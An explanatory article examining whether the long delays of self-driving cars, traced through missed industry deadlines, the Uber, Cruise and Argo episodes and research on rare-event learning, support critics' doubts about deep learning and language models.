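# Self-driving car delays and the long-tail argument against deep learning

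## What is the argument from self-driving cars, and who makes it?

The argument from self-driving cars treats their delays as a reason not to expect too much of deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence. Car makers and technology companies promised driverless cars for the late 2010s and, by the critics' count, spent over $100 billion on them, yet in 2026 the cars still run only in certain places. The critics blame rare traffic situations, which systems trained on data handle badly, and they expect language models such as ChatGPT to disappoint for the same reason. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then a professor of psychology at New York University, first applied the point to cars in 2016 and has pressed it since. Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who advised the US road-safety regulator, makes her own version of the argument.

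Critics were still making the argument in the summer of 2026. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had by then put driverless taxis into 15 US cities, and that its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared to handle. In Ponemon Sullivan Report's *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash* (2026), a co-author of the book *The Plateau Effect* described one Waymo mistake as typical of the odd exceptions that have set back self-driving cars for more than a decade. He predicted that the same exceptions would soon make many promises about AI look silly.

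### How a network learns, and what it has not seen

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined in layers. Input units take in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. Hidden units combine these numbers, and output units give an answer, such as "pedestrian" or an angle for the steering wheel. Every connection between units has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train the network, the computer runs it on an example with a known right answer, measures how far off the output is, and adjusts each weight slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this millions of times with other examples. Deep learning is this procedure with many layers of hidden units. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a pedestrian, so the network's response to a new image depends on weights shaped by earlier images.

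A language model learns from text by the same procedure. Each example is a stretch of writing and the right answer is the next word, so the answers come from the text itself. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions. Marcus writes in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025) that chatbots answer queries, while agents are supposed to do things on a person's behalf, such as booking travel or keeping track of money.

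An edge case is a situation so rare or odd that a system has seen few or no examples like it. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026) defines the industry's term as a situation so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for it. The term is loose, and calling a failure an edge case makes it sound more forgivable than calling it a fault. A federal regulator objected in July 2026 that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". The long tail is the very large number of different edge cases, each of which may never come up again but which together are common enough to matter.

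Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the situations it meets in use. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Marcus explains it with an experiment from 1998. He trained a small network, with a single hidden layer, to repeat the number it was given. The numbers were in binary, and all the training numbers were even. The network could then copy some new even numbers, but it failed systematically on odd ones. This is probably because even numbers end in 0 in binary and odd numbers end in 1 (six is 110, seven is 111), so the rule "the last digit is 0" fit every training example. A person who understood that the task was to copy the number would have no trouble with 111. Marcus concluded that such networks are good at interpolation (filling in between known examples) and poor at extrapolation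 (going beyond them). The network was tiny and its training data very narrow, so the experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often a large network with broad training data would fail in the same way.

Engineers also grade the cars on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road, ready to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, called its operating domain, such as certain districts, speeds and weather conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself wherever a human could, and no company has one. Waymo's cars are Level 4. They are driverless in the sense that no human in the car can take over, but people still help remotely. DSHR (2026), a technology blog, says that a Waymo car that needs help stops somewhere safe and requests advice from remote staff, who do not drive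 it. Tesla's Level 2 system, by contrast, relied on the driver to take over when it could not handle a situation.

### The argument in steps

Neither Marcus nor Cummings sets the argument out formally. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Driverless cars came far later than their makers promised, despite vast amounts of money and data.
2. Rare situations were the main cause of the delay.
3. Systems that learn from data handle rare situations badly, and more data does not cure this.
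4. Language models and AI agents learn in the same way, and they face a world as open-ended as traffic.

Therefore language models and agents, too, will stay unreliable for much longer than their makers promise.

Marcus came close to stating the whole inference in November 2023. He wrote in *Rethinking “driverless cars”* that hopes of soon reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) are "likely wildly unrealistic" if true self-driving is this hard after so much data and money. AGI means a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

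The argument depends on its claim about what caused the delay. If the main causes were poor sensors, slow regulators or a business that lost money on every ride, the missed deadlines would be evidence that executives forecast badly, but very little evidence about neural networks. The claim that learning systems fail in rare situations might still be true, given other evidence such as the even-number experiment, but the cars would be examples of it rather than evidence for it.

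The argument also depends on how much error people will tolerate. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, an interview for the website Edge, Marcus (2016) granted that nobody minds if a recommendation engine suggests three good books and one bad one, but a driverless car has to be right almost every time. According to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI’s Limitations* (2017), he said at a seminar that year that 80% accuracy may be good enough for advertising but not for medical diagnosis or autonomous vehicles. The lesson of the cars therefore applies most directly to uses of language models where one mistake could do serious harm, such as recommending drug doses, and less to uses such as drafting advertising copy.

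"Unreliable for much longer" is vague, too, and critics have meant at least three things by it:

- Never without a new method. More data and computing power will not make present systems reliable in rare situations, and only a different kind of AI will.
- Late but eventually. The systems will get there, in decades where their makers promised years.
- Useful only with humans standing by. The systems may do most of the work, but a person has to remain on hand for the rest.

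Marcus has held all of them at one time or another. In *I lost my license*, written in October 2023 just after California revoked the driverless permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, he called himself a techno-optimist and said he expected reliable self-driving cars to arrive and eventually to be safer than human drivers. But he thought they would need "a much smarter AI", one able to reason, and that the enthusiasm for language models was diverting money from the fundamental research this required. He added that the same "probably holds" for AI agents that organise people's lives. Here he was making the boldest of the claims, that present methods will never be enough. A car that drove reliably almost anywhere on learned software alone would refute it, and one that succeeded by combining learning with explicit reasoning would support it.

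The claim that success will merely come late is easier to defend, because any slow success fits it, but it has little content until somebody names a date. In 2016 Marcus said that all these problems "can be solved eventually" and left open whether they would take ten years or fifty. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot and former head of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, published dated predictions in 2018 about self-driving cars, chatbots and other topics, and has scored them himself every year since, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026). He thinks that having ideas is easy, making them real is hard, and deploying them at scale is harder still. Andrej Karpathy, who led the self-driving software effort at Tesla, has a similar idea in his "march of nines", in which each step from 90% to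 99% to 99.9% reliability takes about as much work as the last.

The self-driving car industry could be large and profitable even if it needs humans on standby, and disputes about that need soon turn into disputes about what "self-driving" means. Brooks points out that the term originally ruled out a remote driver as well as one on board, and he accuses promoters of quietly redefining it. The argument depends on how much of the driving the remote humans do, and whether that share shrinks as the fleets grow.

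### Marcus's case, from leaves to an overturned trailer

Marcus had already made most of the argument in the 2016 interview. He said driverless cars were great in common situations and terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto, but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything unfamiliar. He cited a report that the great triumph of Google's car project in late 2015 had been getting the cars to recognise leaves. He said there were many more things like leaves, and not much data on the uncommon ones. A person who meets a parade can see that there are a lot of people about and decide to wait, without any data on parades. A car might work that out too, or it might fail to match the crowd to anything in its data on individual people. He also expected trouble with driving behaviour, because a system trained among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto might generalise poorly to New York.

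His examples were part of a broader complaint about machine learning itself. Engineers train a system on one set of data and test it on another that resembles the first. If it passes, they have observed that it seems to work on that kind of data, but they have no proof or guarantee that it will work elsewhere. This complaint has held up better than his remark that the systems are "just memorizing things". By his own account, even the 1998 network could handle some numbers it hadn't been trained on, which takes more than memory. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that reliability drops as situations get further from the training examples.

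Marcus returned to the interview in August 2023 and found that nearly every word still applied. California's utilities commission had just let Cruise and Waymo run around the clock across San Francisco, and within a week one car was stuck in concrete and ten others had stalled in a busy street. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, Marcus concluded that however much data these systems train on, "there's always something new". He saw edge cases everywhere, in medicine as much as in driving, and predicted that automated doctors and psychiatrists, all-purpose virtual assistants and home robots would run into the same trouble as the cars. Writing aboard a Boeing 747, he was glad that the autopilot flew most of the way and that there was also a human crew.

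The concrete incident supports Marcus's argument better than the stalled cars do. Concrete is a fair example of something new on the road. The ten stalled cars had lost contact with their control centre, which is evidence that they depended on people far away but hardly evidence about learning from data. Marcus also concedes in the essay that snow and rain were no longer as much of a problem as in 2016, so engineers had evidently been solving some of the problems on his list. He replies that the list has no end. That may well be so, but a car could still be very safe if the remaining problems come up seldom enough. Striking anecdotes cannot settle how often they come up, which is a matter for the mathematics of rare events.

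Marcus made the argument most compactly in 2024, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*. He claims that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers", meaning cases unlike the training data, and that anyone who understands this will see why the most lavish promises about AI cannot be kept. (A reader commented that "long tail" would be the better term, since "outliers" might suggest that there are only a few.) In 2023 Marcus had limited the argument to "mission-critical" systems, where mistakes have serious consequences, but here he expects a whole industry to collapse. The driving record alone cannot support this much larger claim, because people pay language models to do many tasks for which an error rate unthinkable in a car would be acceptable.

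His example comes from a Wall Street Journal video about a fatal crash in which a car ran into an overturned double trailer. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in the video that the system had not been trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer, so it could not identify one. There were lights, but in unusual positions. A human would have seen at once that something big was in the middle of the road.

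The crash is a vivid example, but it is less clear-cut than the post suggests. It killed Steven Hendrickson in May 2021 while he was on his way to work in a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot, according to *WSJ investigation uncovers alarming flaws in Tesla's Autopilot leading to crashes*, a summary on Investing.com. Autopilot is driver assistance, so the crash shows a weakness in a vision system but has no direct bearing on cars built to run without a driver. The summary describes a full-speed collision, but Tesla said the car had begun to brake before the impact and had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel, according to VoiceTube's transcript of the video. The newspaper had video and partial data from the car, so Koopman's diagnosis is a plausible expert reading of the footage.

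Marcus's remedy is to give the car a general rule, "don't run into big things", so that avoiding a trailer doesn't depend on whether the system has seen one at that angle before. Computer scientists call such rules symbolic. In an earlier essay, Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus describes symbols as codes that stand for things and that a program handles by something like algebra. Unlike the even-number network, such a program can handle unfamiliar values. Given x = y + 2, it can find x for any y, because the operation doesn't depend on how closely the new y resembles old ones.

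The idea comes from work Marcus did in the 1990s with the psychologist Steven Pinker on the English past tense. Speakers learn irregular forms such as "sang" and "went" by exposure, and a network that relies on similarity can do the same. But anyone who knows the rule "add -ed" can form the past tense of a newly invented verb, as in Pinker's example that Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev. Marcus and Pinker concluded that the brain uses both methods, and Marcus wants AI to be a similar hybrid. He also cited as evidence a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. The contest predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

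Marcus wants rules abstract enough to apply in new places. In October 2023 he passed on a rumour that Waymo relied on hand-written rules for each small stretch of road, and he counted this against the company because such rules might be useless in another city.

The 2024 post doesn't address how a car would establish that something big is ahead, which it must do before it can apply "don't run into big things". On Koopman's account, that was the step that failed. The same reader raised a version of this problem by asking how Marcus's symbols would connect to things in the world. Lidar, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses, is part of an answer because it measures the distance to a solid object whether or not the software can name it. But in March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus that its lidar had correctly detected, as Cummings recounts in IEEE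 Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). Another part of the software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus, and it rejected the lidar data. A rule against hitting big things would have helped only if it could override the rest of the software.

### Cummings's version

Cummings worked in safety engineering, designing and testing unmanned systems for 20 years before she joined the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, as senior safety adviser in late 2021. Her central claim is that the AI in cars and the AI in chatbots rest on the same principles. She argues that both use statistics to guess the next word or steering input, and that neither understands the context as a person would. She describes a language model as consulting an archive of its training data, which is not quite right,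 since a trained network on its own has only its weights. But those weights come from examples, so her comparison still holds.

Her evidence, unlike Marcus's, comes from ordinary driving. She dwells on phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason, perhaps at a shadow. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. She also describes a Cruise robotaxi that began a left turn in June 2022 and stopped halfway through the intersection, where an oncoming car hit it. The software had predicted that the oncoming car would turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. On her account, these systems failed at judgement under uncertainty, which can happen on a familiar street as well as in front of a parade.

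She also blames other problems. Programmers make mistakes, so human error moves from driving to coding. Models become outdated when streets change or a fleet moves to a city with different buses, which engineers call model drift. She expects language models to lag behind new developments for the same reason. Cars that lose their wireless connection block the road, as about 20 Cruise vehicles once did at the same time. Several of these faults would affect the kind of hybrid system Marcus recommends just as much as a pure neural network.

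Marcus wants a different kind of AI, while Cummings wants regulators with the technical competence to set operating limits and issue permits, and companies that test thoroughly and keep their models up to date. She sees clear advantages in the technology and opposes banning or even pausing it. She also acknowledges that a car can kill people, whereas a language model may produce nonsense, and this difference makes it harder to apply lessons from one to the other.

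Cummings makes almost no use of missed deadlines in her reasoning and makes no forecast about AGI, so the spread of robotaxis since 2023 is more awkward for Marcus than for her. A good safety record would count against her argument, especially if companies achieved it without the oversight she asks for.

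## Which deadlines were missed, and why?

Almost every company that named a date for driverless cars missed it, often by many years. Google co-founder Sergey Brin made one of the first well-known forecasts in September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at Google's headquarters. Brin thought the cars could be safe on public streets within a handful of years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brown signs bill regulating self-driving cars in California*. Chris Urmson, a senior figure in Google's car project until 2016, used to hope his young son would never need a driver's licence, according to the Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019), reprinted from The Economist.

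Car makers were more specific. Ford (2016) announced plans for a "high-volume, fully autonomous" Level 4 car, without a steering wheel or pedals, to enter commercial service in 2021. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019 (Insurance Journal, *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019*, 2017). AP reported that the cars would have no human backup driver. GM's subsidiary Cruise gave up the 2019 date in July of that year (White, *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019*, 2019). Waymo set no date for a large fleet, but it signed deals in 2018 for up to 82,000 vehicles, according to *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, a 2025 blog post.

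| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Cars safe on public streets within a handful of years | Seven years later Waymo, the successor to Google's project, still had safety drivers in its cars in Phoenix |
| Chris Urmson, Google, by 2016 | His son would never need a licence (a hope) | By 2019 he expected the cars to appear gradually over 30 to 50 years, according to Star Tribune |
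| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" by 2017 | Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car in commercial service in 2021 | Ford missed the date and closed Argo AI, its self-driving partner, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021 |
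| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | The date passed without the drive |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019 | Cruise postponed the launch and named no new date |
| Waymo, 2018 | A driverless taxi service in Phoenix by the end of the year | The service covered part of the city, for approved users, with safety drivers |
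| Waymo, 2018 | Orders for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and 20,000 Jaguars | Waymo had about 2,000 cars in commercial service in August 2025 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small robotaxi pilot in 2025, with safety staff on board |
| Elon Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxi rides for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla offered rides only around Austin and San Francisco |

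Some of these deadlines were firmer than others. Dan Ammann, then GM's president, made his forecast conditional on GM continuing "on our current rate of change". Waymo's orders set a ceiling, so it broke no promise by running a small fleet, but negotiating for 62,000 minivans suggests it expected to have far more than 2,000 cars running seven years later. Brin also made a looser forecast that the cars would be on the market within a decade. This came true in a narrow sense, since Waymo was selling driverless rides around Phoenix by 2020. Musk has the least excuse, because he kept naming new dates after missing earlier ones.

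### Were the difficult situations rare?

The critics' next premise is that rare situations caused the delay. The Economist's writer took this view in 2019, citing a light aircraft that had landed on a busy road in Washington state. The writer also thought that such situations had probably contributed to some of the deaths in self-driving cars.

Cruise's problems were more mundane. In 2018, a year before the company's deadline, the technology news site The Information reported that its cars in San Francisco still slowed or stopped for bushes and lane-dividing poles. They also had trouble with lane changes, construction zones, and two-way residential streets with room for only one car. Cruise kept them out of tunnels and away from some intersections with faint traffic lights or merging lanes. Some employees chose not to ride in them because the detours could add 10 or 20 minutes to a trip.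 Before a demonstration for journalists, Cruise trimmed at least one bush so that the cars wouldn't swerve around it.

None of this is rare, and neither are left turns across oncoming traffic. *Self-Driving Cars* (2022), ProgramBusiness' reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that these turns were still giving the industry trouble four years later. Marcus's answer, which he gave to Bloomberg, is that "every unprotected left is a little different."

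This argument has some merit. In December 2017 a Cruise car began to change lanes behind a minivan. The minivan slowed, so the car moved back into its old lane, where a motorcyclist was already passing it. They collided and the motorcycle fell over. The police blamed the motorcyclist for overtaking too early. Lane changes, slowing minivans and motorcycles are all common, but that sequence is less common. Many edge cases are probably familiar things in an unfamiliar arrangement. But if every left turn counts as an edge case because no two are identical, then every failure in traffic is an edge-case failure by definition, and the premise cannot be wrong. Some failures have to count as ordinary, and stopping for a bush is probably one of them.

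It's also unclear whether learning from data caused the delays. Cruise used neural networks to recognise objects, but it seems to have relied mainly on programmers' rules to decide what the car should do in each scenario. These rules made the cars too cautious, because a car that must not move if there is even a slim chance of a bicycle entering its path will often stay still. The programmers also faced a seemingly limitless list of uncommon problems, each needing its own code, so the long tail is a problem for hand-written rules as well as for neural networks. Cruise's system was a hybrid, loosely of the kind Marcus recommends, although he would want fewer and more general rules. Tesla relied much more heavily on learning and also missed its deadlines.

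### Cost, computing power, proof and regulation

In 2017 a long-range lidar sensor cost about $20,000, a large expense for a company that wants tens of thousands of cars, and GM hoped to bring the price down to $300. But Ammann expected each robotaxi to bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, so by GM's own figures the price of lidar would not have prevented a launch. Expensive sensors may help explain why fleets stayed small, but not why the cars still had someone behind the wheel.

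Limited computing power is a more plausible explanation for the delays. A language model can run in a data centre and take several seconds to answer, but a car's onboard computer has to predict the movements of everything around it in a fraction of a second. Anne Widera, a former manager at Waymo and at Uber's self-driving unit, told The Information that a rule-based approach works well in suburbs because there is relatively little to predict. Crowded city streets are common, and a car on one may have pedestrians, bicycles, scooters and motorcycles in view at once. Widera thought that predicting all their paths precisely could take more computing power than a company could afford to put in a car.

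Safety standards also contributed to the delays. Ammann told investors in 2017 that the "bar is very high" and that safety would determine when the cars could run without a driver (Vanian, 2017). Muller reported in *Cruise robotaxis need more work* that Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had vowed not to deploy the cars until the company could prove they were safer than a human driver. When Ammann postponed the launch in 2019, he blamed the "level of performance and safety validation required", according to Symonds (2019) in *Cruise pushes back robo-taxi launch date*. Validation is the evidence that a car drives well enough. A company could have a safe car and still lack that evidence, because deaths are so rare in ordinary driving (about one per 100 million miles in the US) that a convincing comparison with human drivers takes an enormous number of miles.

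The high safety bar and the long tail are parts of the same explanation. Rare situations delay a launch only because mistakes in them can kill. If those mistakes were harmless, a car that could handle all but a few odd situations would have been on sale years ago. Because the effect of each cause depends on the other, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the delay belongs to each.

Regulators did hold up part of GM's plan. White reported that the US Department of Transportation had put off acting for more than a year on the company's request to use cars without steering wheels. But Cruise's existing cars had steering wheels, and Arizona demanded very little. From 2015 the state allowed automated cars on its roads with or without a person inside. From March 2018 a company testing without anyone inside had to state in writing that it met certain conditions, but the state had no process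 for checking the statement, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Yet in the summer of 2019 Waymo's taxis in Arizona still carried human attendants ready to take the wheel. The law did not require them, so Waymo must have had its own reasons for caution.

Lack of money didn't cause the first missed deadlines either. Cruise raised $7.25 billion in the year before it gave up its 2019 deadline. Investors lost faith later. Analysts valued Waymo at $175 billion in 2018, but its most recent funding round before October 2022 implied a value of about $30 billion, according to the Bloomberg article. By then the delays were making money scarce, which was about to cause further delays.

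### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Over the next few seconds, the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other", and as a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that an "other" object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. Uber had not designed the system to account for jaywalkers.

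The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over, because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It was too late, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

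The car had plenty of time to stop. It was still about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand. Even with Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared on automatic braking, and with braking force that could build up only gradually, a car at 45 mph needs only about 140 feet to stop. The sensors had detected a solid object in good time, but the software did not correctly predict where the object was going.

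A person wheeling a bicycle at night may well be unusual input for a classifier, and the changing labels are the kind of failure Marcus would expect. But jaywalking itself is not unusual. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally encountering people who crossed mid-block, and their training covered jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated and managed the risk.

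The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car and rarely checked on the remaining one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that an unmodified car might have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

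So Tempe was mainly a failure of safety management. The system's classification errors mattered, but people at Uber had decided that it should discard an object's path whenever the label changed and wait a second before braking. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and let the car brake hard to reduce the impact of a collision it couldn't avoid. Neither change needed a new kind of AI. The crash also shows why Marcus's rule, "don't run into big things", is hard to apply. A car that brakes for every doubtful detection will keep braking for nothing, which was Uber's reason for the one-second wait.

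Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. In 2020, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, which Urmson had co-founded.

### The closure of Argo AI

Argo AI closed because it lost its backers, not because of a crash. Ford had backed the company since 2017 and Volkswagen since 2020, and Argo had more than 2,000 workers in July 2022. That October, Ford decided to end its support, wrote off $2.7 billion, and moved its spending to driver assistance. *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) reports that Volkswagen also withdrew and that Argo could not find other investors.

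Ford's executives talked mostly about money. On Ford's *F Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), chief executive Jim Farley said that, despite the industry's huge investment in Level 4 cars, "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". The finance chief, John Lawler, expected to wait more than five years for a return. AP (2022) also reported that they saw no path to profit. But Doug Field, who led Ford's technology development, said building a robotaxi for a dense city was "harder than putting a man on the moon", so technical difficulty was part of the financial case.

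Neither company said that Argo's cars had failed in a particular kind of situation, or that they could never work. Farley still believed in Level 4 and expected that Ford might not have to create the technology itself, which implies he thought someone else would. The Ford and Volkswagen chief executives who had agreed the partnership had both left by then. Argo is therefore good evidence that driverless cars were taking longer and costing more than Ford could justify to its shareholders, but poor evidence about what caused the delays and costs.

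### Cruise's crash and closure

Cruise eventually put driverless cars on the road, and in August 2023 California let it run a paid service across San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over, so it moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

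This crash is much closer than Tempe to what critics mean by an edge case. A training set would contain few if any examples of a pedestrian arriving from under another car, while most human drivers would have realised that she might still be beneath them. Pulling over after a crash is sensible nearly every time, but here it made her injuries worse. An engineer could have foreseen that someone might be trapped under the car, but probably not that it would happen this way.

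Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe for the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. The department said Cruise had at first shown it video of the impact but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. A year later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA, and agreed to pay a fine.

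GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 and merged the rest into its work on driver assistance. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. Citing competition suggests that GM still thought robotaxis could work. Cruise's trouble began with an unusual accident, but its lack of candour turned a software fault into a loss of trust. The cost of recovering from that, with Waymo already ahead, probably led GM to end the business.

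### How much of the delay does the long tail explain?

Uber, Ford and GM gave up for different reasons. But all the companies were late, including Waymo, which kept its funding and had no comparable scandal, so the general delay must have had a shared cause. Most likely, driving in cities safely enough for the public to accept was much harder than any of them had expected.

Rare situations are part of that difficulty, and their share has grown with time. They become the main problem only after a company's cars can cope with bushes, merging lanes and left turns, which Cruise's cars could not yet do in 2018. Waymo got further. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer there, said in early 2025 that its fleet met situations every week or month that one driver might meet once in a lifetime, and that such problems now dominated the work. The critics' premise is therefore roughly right about Waymo in the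 2020s, but it does not explain well why companies missed the deadlines they set for 2018 to 2021. They would probably have missed most of those even if nothing unusual ever happened in traffic.

GM's promise had some basis. Cruise reported that its test drivers had taken the wheel less than once per 1,000 miles in the year to November 2017, down from 18.5 times the year before. Another year of the same progress would have brought that to about once in 20,000 miles. But at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 100 miles a day, would still have needed a driver to take over about five times a day, with nobody on board to do it. Companies also had a lot of freedom over what to report, and one person who had worked at Cruise told The Information not to pay attention to any of the figures.

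Ford had less evidence to support its forecast. When it promised high volumes in five years, it was planning to expand its test fleet that year to about 30 cars. Tesla had been selling "full self-driving" for more than a year when Anthony Levandowski, a pioneer of Google's project, found that it had reported no autonomous test miles in California since Musk's latest demonstration. Tesla's customers were driving many miles with driver assistance, but these did not count as autonomous test miles. All three companies also had investors to impress, and GM's share price had recently surged on its plans for electric and self-driving cars.

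Experienced engineers were also too optimistic, and in their case the long tail is more to blame. Google's cars had completed ten separate 100-mile routes by 2010. Karpathy had what he remembers as a perfect ride in a Google car around 2014, and thought the technology was very close. Levandowski says he felt 90% of the way there for most of the years after his first self-driving Prius in 2008. Sacha Arnoud, a director of engineering at Waymo, said, "When you're 90% done you still have 90% to go." A demonstration consists almost entirely of common situations, so a car can pass it without showing much about how it handles rare ones.

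A missed deadline can reflect a poor forecast as well as a flawed method. If Ford had promised its car for 2035, the same faulty prototypes would have been on schedule in 2021. Better forecasts were available at the time. In 2018, a person with direct knowledge of Cruise's technology told The Information that driverless cars would probably take another decade to become widely used in major cities. With Waymo in 15 US cities by the summer of 2026, that estimate looks far better than GM's, though both drew on knowledge of the same cars.

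## Why are rare cases hard for a system that learns from data?

Rare cases are hard to learn partly because even a huge sample may contain few or none of them. In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, a book extract in Nautilus, the computer scientist Hector Levesque shows how misleading such a sample can be. He imagines a trillion numbers. Nearly all are small, but a thousand are around 100 trillion, and those few raise the average to 100,000.

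Someone who doesn't know this tries to estimate the average by drawing numbers at random. The first ten draws average 100. Over more draws, about one number in a thousand is near 1 million, which raises the running average to about 1,000, where it stays. After a million draws, a 10 billion turns up and raises the average to about 10,000. After a billion draws it is still about 10,000, a tenth of the true average.

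The person could miss every giant without being unlucky. Each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of landing on any of the thousand giants, so a million draws would miss all of them 99.9% of the time. Even a billion draws would miss them about 37% of the time.

Levesque then asks the reader to treat each number as the yearly deaths from a new technology in one run of a simulation. The technology is meant to replace something that kills 36,000 people a year, which was roughly the number of US road deaths in 2012. After a billion runs, the technology seems to cut deaths to 10,000 a year, when it would actually raise them to 100,000.

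Cars are a milder case because a single crash kills a few people at most, so the average number of deaths per mile stabilizes after enough driving. The long tail in driving is the variety of situations a car can encounter. Levesque's sampling problem still applies, because a situation that arises once in a billion miles will probably be missing from a million miles of recordings. A network may also fail to learn a rare case even when the recordings contain it.

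### The curse of rarity

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study automated driving, call this second difficulty the curse of rarity. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), they argue that dangerous moments are so rare, in an environment with so many variables, that most driving data contains very little information about them. They don't consider the shape of the distribution essential, and they complain that people use "long-tail challenge" as a catchphrase without defining it.

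Liu and Feng's argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which training should adjust a network's weights. The computer estimates it from a batch of examples, each of which pushes the weights one way or another. Suppose the pushes from ordinary scenes cancel out on average, and only the dangerous scenes push consistently. Adding up all the pushes in the batch and adding up only those from dangerous scenes then both give the right direction on average, but the first method is much noisier. If dangerous scenes make up a share ρ of the data, its variance (the average squared error) is at least 1/ρ times as large. An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), gives one in a million as an example of ρ, which makes the variance at least a million times as large.

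The variance is proportional to 1/ρ. The later version calls this exponential growth because it measures rarity by the number of zeros, so that one in a thousand scores 3 and one in a million scores 6. Exponential growth in the number of zeros is the same as growth proportional to 1/ρ, so the description sounds worse than it is.

The million-fold figure also assumes that an ordinary scene changes the weights about as much as a dangerous one does. Liu and Feng say this is closest to true at the start of training, when the weights are random. The noise should fade as the network makes fewer mistakes in ordinary driving, unless something sustains it.

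The problem also gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Liu and Feng point out that the network needs data on near misses as well as crashes, since crashes show what goes wrong but not how a car successfully escapes danger.

### Signal and noise in the tail

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, offer an explanation for why the noise persists. They observe that ordinary driving often has several right answers. A driver could safely merge now or wait, but the recording shows only what one driver did. Training therefore pushes a network towards the recorded choice even if the network already gives both options the correct odds.

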